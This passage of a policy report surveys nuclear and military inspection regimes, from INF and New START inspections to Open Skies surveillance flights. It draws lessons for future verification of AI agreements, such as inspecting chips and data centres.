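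Fear of a first strike explains the refusals of the 1950s well, but it explains those of the late 1970s less well, because the two arsenals were roughly equal by then. The policy changed only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Gorbachev thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the Soviet economy. In December 1985 he wrote to President Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined a halt to nuclear testing, *Time* reported.

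The first agreement came in September 1986 at a conference in Stockholm, where the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military manoeuvres. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) credits the agreement to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, who overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Hotta does not think the Chernobyl accident that April was decisive. In May 1987 an amateur West German pilot flew a Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to remove officers who opposed the INF Treaty.

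Washington had demanded strict inspection for years and now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1987) noted that Reagan, who had vowed to reduce Soviet spying, might have to accept Soviet inspectors permanently at secret installations. In late March 1987 Moscow proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which Savranskaya and Blanton say went well beyond what the Americans would accept. The final treaty limited inspectors to sites that the two governments had listed.

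### Inspections under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Over the next three years, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, along with their launchers. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the nuclear explosives. Crews removed these and the guidance systems before the missiles reached the destruction sites.

The inspections were party-on-party. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, find that bilateral arms control treaties use this model 95 per cent of the time. But American missiles were also based in five West European countries, and Soviet ones in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, so those governments had to let the inspectors in too.

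The table follows the rules in Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

| Inspection | When | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Whether missiles and launchers matched the declared numbers and places |
| Elimination | During destruction, or after it | Whether crews destroyed each item in the agreed way |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure | Whether the missiles and equipment had gone |
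| Short-notice | Up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five and 10 for five | Whether open sites matched the declarations and closed ones stayed closed |
| Portal monitoring | Continuously, for up to 13 years | Whether banned missiles were leaving a factory |

In the first two months, American teams made 129 baseline inspections and Soviet teams made 31, because the Soviet Union had spread its missiles over far more sites. The inspections generally confirmed the declarations.

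For a short-notice inspection, the visiting side gave at least 16 hours' warning before its team landed but named the site only after the team arrived. The host then had an hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned item and post people at the exits.

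Inspectors could view and measure a missile only from the outside. They could bring cameras, but their escorts took the photographs, using instant film that gave each side a print. If the inspectors could not identify an object, the escorts had to explain it on the spot or photograph it for the report.

The team wrote its report within two hours of finishing the inspection. The report listed what the inspectors had counted and measured, along with any unresolved questions. Neither the inspectors nor their escorts could say whether the host had broken the treaty, which was for their governments to decide.

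### Thirteen years at the factory gates

A factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling its permitted lookalike, the SS-25, which travelled in a similar canister and railcar. The main difference was inside, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, with a second stage 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the American inspection agency's official history.

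Up to 30 Americans lived next to the plant from July 1988, working in shifts around the clock. They could patrol the perimeter but never enter the factory. Anything large enough to hold an SS-20 had to leave through one gate, on a single road or railway line. Sensors monitored two smaller exits. The Soviet side declared each large shipment in advance. The inspectors could then weigh and measure the railcar and X-ray the canister to find the length and diameter of the missile stage inside.

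Eight times a year, the American inspectors could also have a canister opened to look at the missile inside. They chose the canister, so the factory could not know in advance which one would be safe for hiding an SS-20.

Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II. The United States offered the plant to make the inspections reciprocal. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left it each week. For more than a year, the inspectors had no permanent monitoring equipment and checked large loads with a tape measure and a fixed rod. A load had to be at least 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres wide to hide a Pershing II first stage.

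The most serious dispute at Votkinsk was over CargoScan, the American X-ray machine. In February 1990 the Americans declared it ready. Soviet officials disagreed, and worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details they would reveal, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. On 1 March they refused to let a railcar through the machine. The car stayed under constant watch in a building in the American compound while officials in both capitals argued.

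On 9 March Soviet officials moved the missile out without a scan, and two more followed. The Americans measured the later railcars by hand and used their separate right to have the first canister opened. The US secretary of state protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new operating procedures. By the end of March the machine was scanning missiles. The dispute delayed scanning for about a month, but the other checks still worked.

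Portal monitoring depended on the missile's size, since an SS-20 was too large to hide from a guard. An AI model's weights, however, can leave a building on a portable drive or through a cable.

### One New START inspection

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, brought inspections to long-range missiles in the 1990s. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many each missile carried. This method gave the United States a count of more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, although the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

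New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the warheads actually loaded on missiles. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were Type Two, at places that held only non-deployed systems, such as storage sites.

An American Type One inspection of a Russian missile base began with at least 32 hours' notice. A team of up to ten flew to Moscow or Ulan-Ude and named the base after landing. Russian officers restricted movement at the base and took the team there. They then told the Americans how many missiles the base had and how many warheads each one carried.

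The American inspectors chose one missile. Russian crews prepared its front section out of sight and could put a separate cover over each warhead. The inspectors then counted the covered warheads without seeing their design.

One missile is a small sample, but the host did not know which one the team would choose. If a tenth of Russia's missiles had carried more warheads than declared, a team that picked one at random would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile. Over ten independent picks, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 65 per cent.

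Inspectors also read serial numbers, called unique identifiers, which every missile and bomber had. The two sides notified each other when a missile or bomber moved or left service. An inspector who found a missile at a base where it was not recorded would have uncovered a false declaration or a missed notification.

When the host said that an object near the warheads was not nuclear, inspectors could measure the neutrons in the surrounding area and again beside the object. Plutonium emits neutrons, so a reading no higher than the background supported the host's statement. The test is weaker for highly enriched uranium, which emits very few. The two sides signed a factual report at the end of the inspection.

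New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that each Type One visit covered what had previously taken two inspections, which made the totals equal, and that inspectors had to cover only 35 Russian sites instead of 70 across four countries. Admiral Mullen, then America's most senior military officer, said there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility". This is true only if each Type One visit counts as two. If every visit counts as one, the number of inspections per facility rose by about 29 per cent.

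By October 2012, well before the end of the treaty's second year, the Americans had made 14 of the 18 inspections they were allowed that year and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The State Department counted 328 inspections by both countries before inspections stopped in 2020, and more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. At 18 inspections per country per year, nine full years would make 324, so both sides used essentially every inspection they were allowed.

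### Confirming a fact about a secret object

The covers and escorts were forms of managed access, and they worked because the inspectors needed only a count or a length. The neutron test was also fairly safe for the host, because a reading that matches the background reveals nothing about a warhead's design.

Proving that an object is a warhead is harder. Its radiation can show that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement can also reveal how much and what kind. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the full measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and displays only "yes" or "no". American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No treaty has used one to confirm warheads.

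Both sides have to trust the box. The host fears that it will record or transmit the secret measurement, and the inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to show "yes". Whichever side supplies the box, the other side's fear grows. The two sides can design it together, test it on known materials and build several identical copies. The inspectors can then choose one copy at random for use and take another apart.

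Missile inspectors faced a simpler version of this problem with their ordinary equipment. INF escorts checked at the airport that the visitors' instruments could do nothing beyond the inspection. Under START I, teams could keep radiation detectors in the host country in tamper-evident containers. If the containers were intact but none of the detectors worked, the team could use another set it had brought, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 15 to the Inspection Protocol*.

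### The Joint Verification Experiment

The most ambitious trial of shared equipment involved two nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it, but both governments said they were observing the limit. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding it, and the two sides disagreed about how to measure a test's yield.

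Seismometers in other countries could record the tremor, but the same explosion makes a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others, so an estimate of a Soviet test's yield based on experience in Nevada could be too high. Washington preferred CORRTEX, in which engineers bury a cable in a hole about 50 feet from the one holding the bomb. *Test ban compliance* explains that the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable gives the yield. CORRTEX requires foreigners and their equipment to be very close to a nuclear device, whereas a seismometer can be thousands of kilometres away.

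Weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats resolve this argument. They proposed that each side measure one of the other's tests, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August 1988. Four weeks later, American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Each team could compare the methods on the same explosion and see how the other side worked.

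The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, with new verification rules. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making ratification possible. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993) gives a wider account, in which talks from 1982 to 1990 produced the new procedures and changed attitudes about whether Moscow had complied. Relations had improved greatly by then, so the experiment was probably not the only reason for ratification. But it let the governments test the disputed method before they had to rely on it. The United States and China could similarly try out equipment for checking AI chips before agreeing on any limits.

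### How well nuclear inspection worked

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them, but weaker systems did fail. Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on the sites that states declared, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon using secret ones.

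A violation that nobody found would not appear in the record. The satellites and spies that each side used alongside the inspectors also deserve part of the credit. INF inspections ended in May 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range.

By then inspectors could not easily have settled the matter. Russia denied the charge and in January 2019 displayed what it said was the missile's canister. American officials stayed away, because looking at a parked missile would not show how far it could fly. Detecting the violation did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the treaty ended when the United States withdrew that August.

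Baker draws two main lessons for AI. Engineers would need to develop ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them, and governments should start with a limited system that they could expand. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they opened the bases of their more important long-range missiles to inspectors. Baker also thinks states could accept disclosing the locations of data centres, since the two superpowers disclosed the locations of their missile bases.

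The missile treaties support the second lesson well, but it has a drawback. Inspectors reached long-range missiles several years after the first INF visits, and by then the Cold War was over. AI rivals might not have as much time, and their relations might not improve as much.

### How New START inspections ended

In March 2020 Washington and Moscow paused inspections because of the pandemic. They extended New START for five years in early 2021, but inspections did not resume. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, saying the move was temporary. It argued that Western sanctions and airspace closures kept its inspectors from travelling, so only the Americans would benefit from renewed visits. Washington replied that Russian inspectors could still reach the United States.

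The treaty's consultative commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting at the last moment. In a podcast that month, *New New START or New Finish?*, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked how to carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war.

On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Ukrainian drones had struck the base at Engels the previous December. The United States then stopped sending Russia most of the data the treaty required and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

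Officials could have settled the dispute over travel with visas and flight permits, but the war was a harder obstacle. Engels was a nuclear bomber base, and its aircraft were also launching conventional missiles at Ukraine. American inspectors there would have come from a country that was arming Ukraine, and even a routine count of aircraft could have helped an attacker.

Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits and give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Satellite images could still show how many silos and bombers there were, but not how many warheads a missile carried. The State Department later told Congress that it could not certify that Russia was complying with the warhead limit, although it did not think Russia had exceeded the limit by much.

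New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China.

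Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the expiry. He said the Americans had confirmed they were ready to quickly return stored warheads to service and to refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, according to the state broadcaster Vesti's *Гатилов* (2026). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

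The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). No treaty has replaced New START, and American and Russian inspectors are not visiting each other's missile bases.

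## Open Skies: shared surveillance flights

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, a state's officers could fly over a rival's territory and photograph any point in it, with the rival's officers aboard. Missile inspectors, by contrast, could visit only the sites the two governments had listed.

### From Eisenhower's offer to the 1992 treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed shared surveillance flights in 1955 to reduce the risk of war. Neither side had satellites yet, so Washington would have learned a great deal about the closed Soviet Union from aerial photographs. Moscow refused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), Soviet leaders regarded overflights as espionage and thought the United States had more to gain. The second objection was fair, because much of what Soviet aircraft could have photographed in the United States was not secret.

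President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites, and the main purpose was to make Europe's armies less likely to misread each other as the Cold War ended. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992.

The treaty took almost ten more years to come into force. According to the text published by the Government of Canada, it needed 20 ratifications, including one from every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year. Any of the larger states could therefore delay it. The last necessary ratification came in November 2001, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, and flights could begin on 1 January 2002. The treaty eventually had 34 members.

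### An American flight over Russia

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) sets out the procedure for a flight in detail. When the United States wanted to fly over Russia, it had to notify Moscow at least 72 hours before its team arrived and tell all the other members at the same time. The notice named the team and gave the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia had 24 hours to acknowledge it and could supply the aircraft itself.

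An American aircraft first had to land at an agreed airport, such as Kubinka near Moscow. On the way, its cameras were blocked by covers that the crew could not remove from inside. Russian officials checked the covers on arrival. According to the treaty annexes in *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, they then had up to eight hours to examine the aircraft and could use X-ray and ultrasonic equipment. They were looking for hidden sensors and for cameras that differed from the approved ones.

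The Americans also handed over a mission plan with the exact route. Russia had four hours to accept it or propose changes because of the weather, the state of the airfields or a conflict with the treaty's rules. Its changes could not prevent the Americans from observing any place. If the two sides had not agreed within eight hours, the Americans could cancel the flight without it counting against their yearly allowance. If they had agreed, the Americans could take off 24 hours after submitting the plan.

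Russia had at least four days' warning that a flight was coming, but perhaps only one day's of where it would go. INF inspectors had given as little as 16 hours' notice. Four days is enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise or move some vehicles into a shed, but not to hide an airfield.

During the flight, two Russian monitors and an interpreter were on board, plus one more monitor for each sensor control station. The aircraft had to fly directly between the points in the plan and could not circle over a target or cross its own path. Two researchers quoted in The Moscow Times' *What is the Open Skies Treaty and why is US quitting* described the shared aircraft as the treaty's unique feature. Sharing the aircraft put the flights between party-on-party inspection and joint inspection, since one state chose what to look at but officials of both were there when the pictures were taken.

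The crew could not transmit any images from the air. After the flight, officials sealed the film in containers with both sides present. Whichever side developed the film had to admit up to two officials from the other side, who could watch every step from opening the containers to printing copies.

If the cameras produced two original negatives, the side that had not supplied the aircraft chose one and the other side kept the second. The side that controlled the cameras therefore could not tamper with one film and be sure of handing over that one. If there was only one negative, the observing state could keep it and the host could have a copy immediately. Inspectors and hosts could share the records of an AI data centre in a similar way, with each side keeping a copy made in front of both.

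Both sides signed a report on the flight, and every member received it within seven days. Any member could then buy copies of the images, as the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* explains. Portugal, which had to accept only two flights a year, could order the photographs the Americans had taken of Siberia.

### Quotas, cameras and the choice of aircraft

Each state's quota is the number of flights it must accept in a year. The United States had a quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus shared a quota of 42. Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Turkey, Canada and Ukraine had 12 each. No state may carry out more flights than it must accept, or use more than half of another state's quota.

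The equal quotas didn't lead to equal numbers of flights. The first yearly distribution gave other members 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, eight of them American. Russia and Belarus received 26 flights, but only four were over the United States, and the rest were over Canada and Europe. No other state had a flight over the United States, so the United States expected four flights against a quota of 42.

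The treaty allows four kinds of sensor and limits each one's "ground resolution", the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared scanner, which records heat | 50 centimetres |
| Radar | 3 metres |

The camera's limits are a form of managed access. According to the Congressional Research Service, analysts could use images of this quality to follow military forces, factories, roads and railways, but could not make out sensitive details of items such as electronic equipment.

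A camera captures finer detail from lower down, so the limit on optical resolution sets a minimum height for each camera. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres, the limit, from 2,000 metres would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres, so its crew could not use it below 2,000 metres. To find each camera's minimum height, officials fly it over a pattern of black and white bars on the ground and look for the narrowest bar they can distinguish in the picture.

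These tests are part of a week-long certification that every member may attend. Up to 40 foreign officials can examine the aircraft on the ground and watch the test flight, and they must agree on a report before anyone can use the aircraft. States that stay away cannot reject the result afterwards. The cameras must also be models that every member can buy. Certification means members can have arguments like the one over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk before any inspection depends on the equipment, but it also gives any state that attends a chance to block a new aircraft.

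Observers have unusually broad access. A host can't declare any military base off limits, and it must allow observation even in airspace it has closed as dangerous. This prevents it from using undeclared sites as hiding places, as states can under the Florence agreement in the Balkans. The main geographical restriction is that an aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty.

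The host has the right to supply the aircraft, which addresses the fear that a visiting aircraft might carry hidden equipment that the inspectors had missed. The visitors may then fear that the host will supply poor cameras, so the treaty requires the host to provide every type of sensor at the best permitted quality, with some leeway for radar. The visitors may inspect the sensors before take-off and put their own representatives beside the operators.

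### What the flights added

The members had carried out 1,500 flights by October 2019, about 84 a year. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to the State Department.

The flights gave the United States little new information. Most analysts had expected this when the country signed the treaty, because American satellites could already photograph the same places. Davis explains in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that aircraft did have some technical advantages. A satellite follows a fixed orbit and may pass over a site when it is cloudy, while an aircraft can take a different route or wait a day.

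Most members had no observation satellites. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, argued that for these countries the flights were the only way to get timely pictures of something that worried them. They didn't need their own aircraft, since they could join another country's mission. This helped the United States indirectly, because an ally with its own evidence was less likely to panic or to depend entirely on what Washington told it.

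A state could also invite flights over its own territory outside the quotas. Ukraine did this in 2014, when flights helped to monitor activity along its border with Russia. In December 2018 the United States flew another such mission over Ukraine, with observers from several allied countries, after Russia fired on and seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. The Pentagon said it had timed the flight to reaffirm its commitment to Ukraine, so the presence of the aircraft was probably more important than the photographs.

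### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

From 2010 Russia banned flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it had recognised as independent after its war with Georgia in 2008. Russia said the treaty required aircraft to keep this distance from the border of a state that had not joined, and neither region had. The United States and other members still regarded the regions as part of Georgia, which was a member, so they held that the rule did not apply.

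Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. The treaty's members distribute each year's flights by consensus, and this dispute over a narrow strip of land kept them from agreeing on a distribution for 2018. No member made regular flights that year, much as one delegation in Istanbul could hold up every grain ship. The treaty says that if members can't agree about a particular state, its allocation from the previous year stays in place, but this provision did not keep the 2018 flights going. The members resumed flights in 2019 without having settled the dispute.

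The other long-running dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft. Other members said the limit broke the treaty and left part of the territory unseen. The treaty's annexes support their objection, because they set separate distance limits for Greenland and the Faroe Islands, which are detached parts of Denmark, but none for Kaliningrad. Safety might justify changing a particular route, but not a permanent limit that the members never approved.

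In 2017 the United States retaliated by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stopping Russian crews from staying overnight at two air force bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields American aircraft could use. In September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian flight observe a military exercise. It cited flight safety and said the United States had turned down a different time, but a flight after the exercise would have missed what the two countries wanted to see.

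Russia showed a small sign of flexibility in February 2020, when it let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. Davis finds the reason unclear but suggests Moscow may have wanted to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

### The United States and Russia leave

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw from the treaty in six months. Secretary of State Michael Pompeo said Russian violations had made American membership "untenable", citing Kaliningrad, the Georgian border and the refused flight, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. Republicans in Congress also said Russia was exploiting the treaty. One from Arkansas said the treaty had "died an asset of Russian intelligence", The Washington Times (2020) reported.

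Opponents of the withdrawal did not deny that Russia had restricted flights. Twelve European governments said they shared the concern but would keep the treaty. A group of 16 retired commanders and defence ministers, including a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, pointed out that Russia could still photograph American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. There was also a legal objection. The administration ignored Congress's requirement of 120 days' warning before it gave notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty Pullout An Irresponsible National Security Misstep*. David Koplow, a law professor whose guest article appeared in Krepon's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), noted that the Constitution does not specify how to leave a treaty.

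The case against leaving the treaty was stronger. The restrictions covered a small part of Russia, and by leaving, the United States gave up its right to fly over the rest. No other member thought the violations were serious enough to endanger the treaty. Frustration was still understandable, because ten years of complaints about the Georgian border had achieved nothing.

The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee in writing that they would allow flights over American bases on their territory and would not pass images to states outside the treaty. It gave them until 1 January 2021. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking.

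The second demand concerned a real weakness in sharing data. The United States lost its right to the images when it left the treaty, but its NATO allies in the treaty could still order pictures of Russian bases and secretly give Washington a copy. Members may use the data only for the treaty's purposes, but Russia had no way to check that they complied. A written promise would not have changed that, so the demand may have been partly a way to blame the Europeans for Russia's departure.

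Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave the treaty. President Biden had criticised Trump's decision to withdraw, but in May his administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin. It worried that rejoining while violations continued would "send the wrong message". The US Air Force retired its two Open Skies aircraft. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021 (Graef, *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*).

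The treaty still has 32 members, and their commission meets in Vienna, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. When Russia decided to leave, some feared the treaty might lose its rationale, according to Rammer's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Most of the remaining members are allies with little reason to inspect each other. Katarina Kertysova of the European Leadership Network still saw value in flights over Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*.

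In November 2026 European diplomats told the Financial Times that they were ready to discuss reviving Open Skies with Russia (Meduza, *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia*, 2026). Russia would probably have to reapply, and Ukraine or Georgia could block its application because the treaty's commission decides by consensus.

### Did satellites make the treaty obsolete?

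Satellites are a strong competitor to the flights for gathering intelligence. Companies sell satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly finer than the treaty's limit, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Satellites also require no advance notice or consent. Commercial images weaken Shultz's argument too, because a small country can now buy pictures of a neighbour that it could once get only from an Open Skies flight.

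The dispute over violations gave the United States a reason to leave the treaty, and satellites meant it lost little by leaving. Satellites don't explain the breakdown well by themselves, because Washington and Moscow both had them when Bush revived the idea in 1989, and members still made surveillance flights for almost two decades.

The critics' claims that the images were worthless and that they were valuable to Russian intelligence are also hard to reconcile. Some American officials thought both could be true, because Russia's satellites were weak and better cameras on its aircraft might make up for that. Others replied that Russia could buy sharper images from commercial satellites.

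The best argument for the flights is that neither side could easily dispute the pictures. A government that publishes an image from a spy satellite reveals what the satellite can do, and the accused state can call the image a fake. A commercial image doesn't reveal the spy satellite's abilities, but the accused state can still call it a fake. An Open Skies host had inspected the camera, sat beside its operator and received its own copy of the pictures. It could still argue about what they meant, for example whether a column of tanks was on exercise or preparing to attack.

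There is little evidence that the flights settled any serious dispute. The 2014 flights did not stop the war in eastern Ukraine, and the disputes over Kaliningrad and Georgia were about where aircraft could fly, which photographs could not resolve. Governments still acted as if the images were worth having. Germany and Russia both acquired new aircraft for the flights, and Russia made control of the images one of its two conditions for staying in the treaty.

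## What sustained these arrangements and what ended them

The table compares the seven main arrangements. "Bosnia" is the Florence agreement, which also covers Croatia, Serbia and Montenegro.

| Arrangement | Hostility | Who inspected what, and where | Trigger | Secrets exposed | Each side's gain | Lifespan and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | Open war | Russians, Ukrainians, Turks and UN staff searched grain ships in Turkish waters | Every voyage, in and out | Almost none | Ukraine exported grain; Russia kept weapons off the ships and got promises about its own exports | 2022–2023; Russia let it expire |
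| Indus | Rivalry with three wars | Engineers from both countries toured river works in both | Every five years, or on request | Few | India developed the eastern rivers; Pakistan saw what India built upstream | 1960–2025; India suspended the treaty after a terrorist attack |
| Korea | Ceasefire | Officers from four "neutral" countries watched troops and weapons arrive at ten ports of entry | Permanent teams, plus mobile teams on request | Military supplies, ships in harbour | Each could hope to limit the other, but both wanted to rearm | 1953–1956; the UN Command suspended it, citing northern obstruction |
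| Bosnia | Peace settlement after a war | Each party's officers counted the others' heavy weapons at declared sites | Yearly quota | Location and size of units | Limits on the neighbours' armies | Since 1996; still running |
| Incidents at Sea | Armed rivalry | No inspectors; each navy watched the other outside territorial waters | Any encounter, then a yearly review | Almost none | Less risk of collision | Since 1972; in force in late 2023 |
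| Missile treaties | Armed rivalry | American and Soviet (later Russian) officers checked missiles at listed bases and factories | Quotas; continuous at two factories | Base layouts, some missile details | Each had a reliable count of the other's missiles | INF 1988–2001, ended on schedule; New START 2011–2020, stopped by the pandemic and then by Russia |
| Open Skies | Armed rivalry | One state's officers photographed any part of another's territory, with the host's officers aboard | Yearly quota | Whatever a 30-centimetre image shows | Pictures that both sides had seen taken | Since 2002; the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |

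### Eight features tested

Each arrangement has some feature that in hindsight looks like the reason it worked. A simple way to test such an explanation is to check it against the other six arrangements. A feature is necessary if every arrangement that lasted had it, and sufficient if every arrangement that had it lasted. In the next table, an arrangement counts as lasting if it operated for at least ten years, and the missile treaties count as one arrangement.

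| Feature | Black Sea | Indus | Korea | Bosnia | At sea | Missiles | Open Skies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing gain for both sides | Doubtful | Uneven | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uneven |
| Narrow object | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neutral ground | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Third party in the inspections | Yes | No | Yes | At first | No | No | No |
| Reciprocity | No | Uneven | On paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
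| Fixed quotas | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Technical channel for disputes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renewal every few months | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Lasted ten years** | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the features are neither necessary nor sufficient for an arrangement to last: a narrow object, neutral ground, a third party, reciprocity and frequent renewal. Neutral ground spared Russia and Ukraine from admitting each other's inspectors, but the grain deal lasted less than a year. Missile inspectors, by contrast, worked on the rival's bases for most of three decades. The grain deal also had a narrow object, while Open Skies covered whole countries and lasted much longer, probably because its limit on image quality protected some of the same secrets that a narrow object would have.

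The Korean armistice placed the same ban on both sides, but this equality meant little because most of the visible traffic went through southern ports. The Indus tours lasted for decades even though they were unequal. An unequal arrangement gives leverage to the side that needs it less, and both India and Russia used that leverage.

Frequent renewal gave Russia a date every few months on which to make demands. A state that expects to have more leverage may want such dates. When New START was due to expire in February 2021, some American experts wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating about weapons the treaty did not cover, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The Biden administration agreed to five years without conditions. But a long term does not guarantee continued inspections either. Russia closed its bases to inspectors 18 months into that extension.

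Fixed quotas do better in this test. All three arrangements with full quotas lasted, and a quota would have dealt with the main weakness in Istanbul, where the least willing delegation set the pace of inspections. Quotas are not necessary, since the navies' arrangement lasted without them. Where they are used, they have to take effect automatically, which the Open Skies quotas failed to do in 2018.

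All seven arrangements had some forum where officials could raise disputes, so a forum may be necessary but is not sufficient. GCSP (2026), a security policy centre in Geneva, suggests the loose framework in Istanbul as a model for quickly connecting the parties to a future ceasefire with technical experts. This would suit problems like the one with the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, which specialists solved in days once they were in the same place, but it would not have settled whether Abkhazia was part of Georgia.

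A continuing gain for both sides comes closest to being necessary, but it is also the hardest feature to measure. Independent signs of a gain, such as India's growing irrigated area or the Soviet navy's worries about its young captains, are more convincing than a state's decision to stay in an arrangement. Treating that decision as proof of a gain makes the explanation circular. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully ask how to enforce it. Even a gain may not be enough to keep inspectors in place. Russia promised to respect New START's limits after it had stopped the inspections, so it apparently still saw some value in the limits.

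Seven cases are too few to support many further conclusions, because eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways. Features also tend to occur together. Bosnia, the missile treaties and Open Skies all had quotas and reciprocity, and the parties to all three were at peace when inspections began, so comparing them cannot show which of these features mattered most.

### Third parties get the hardest cases

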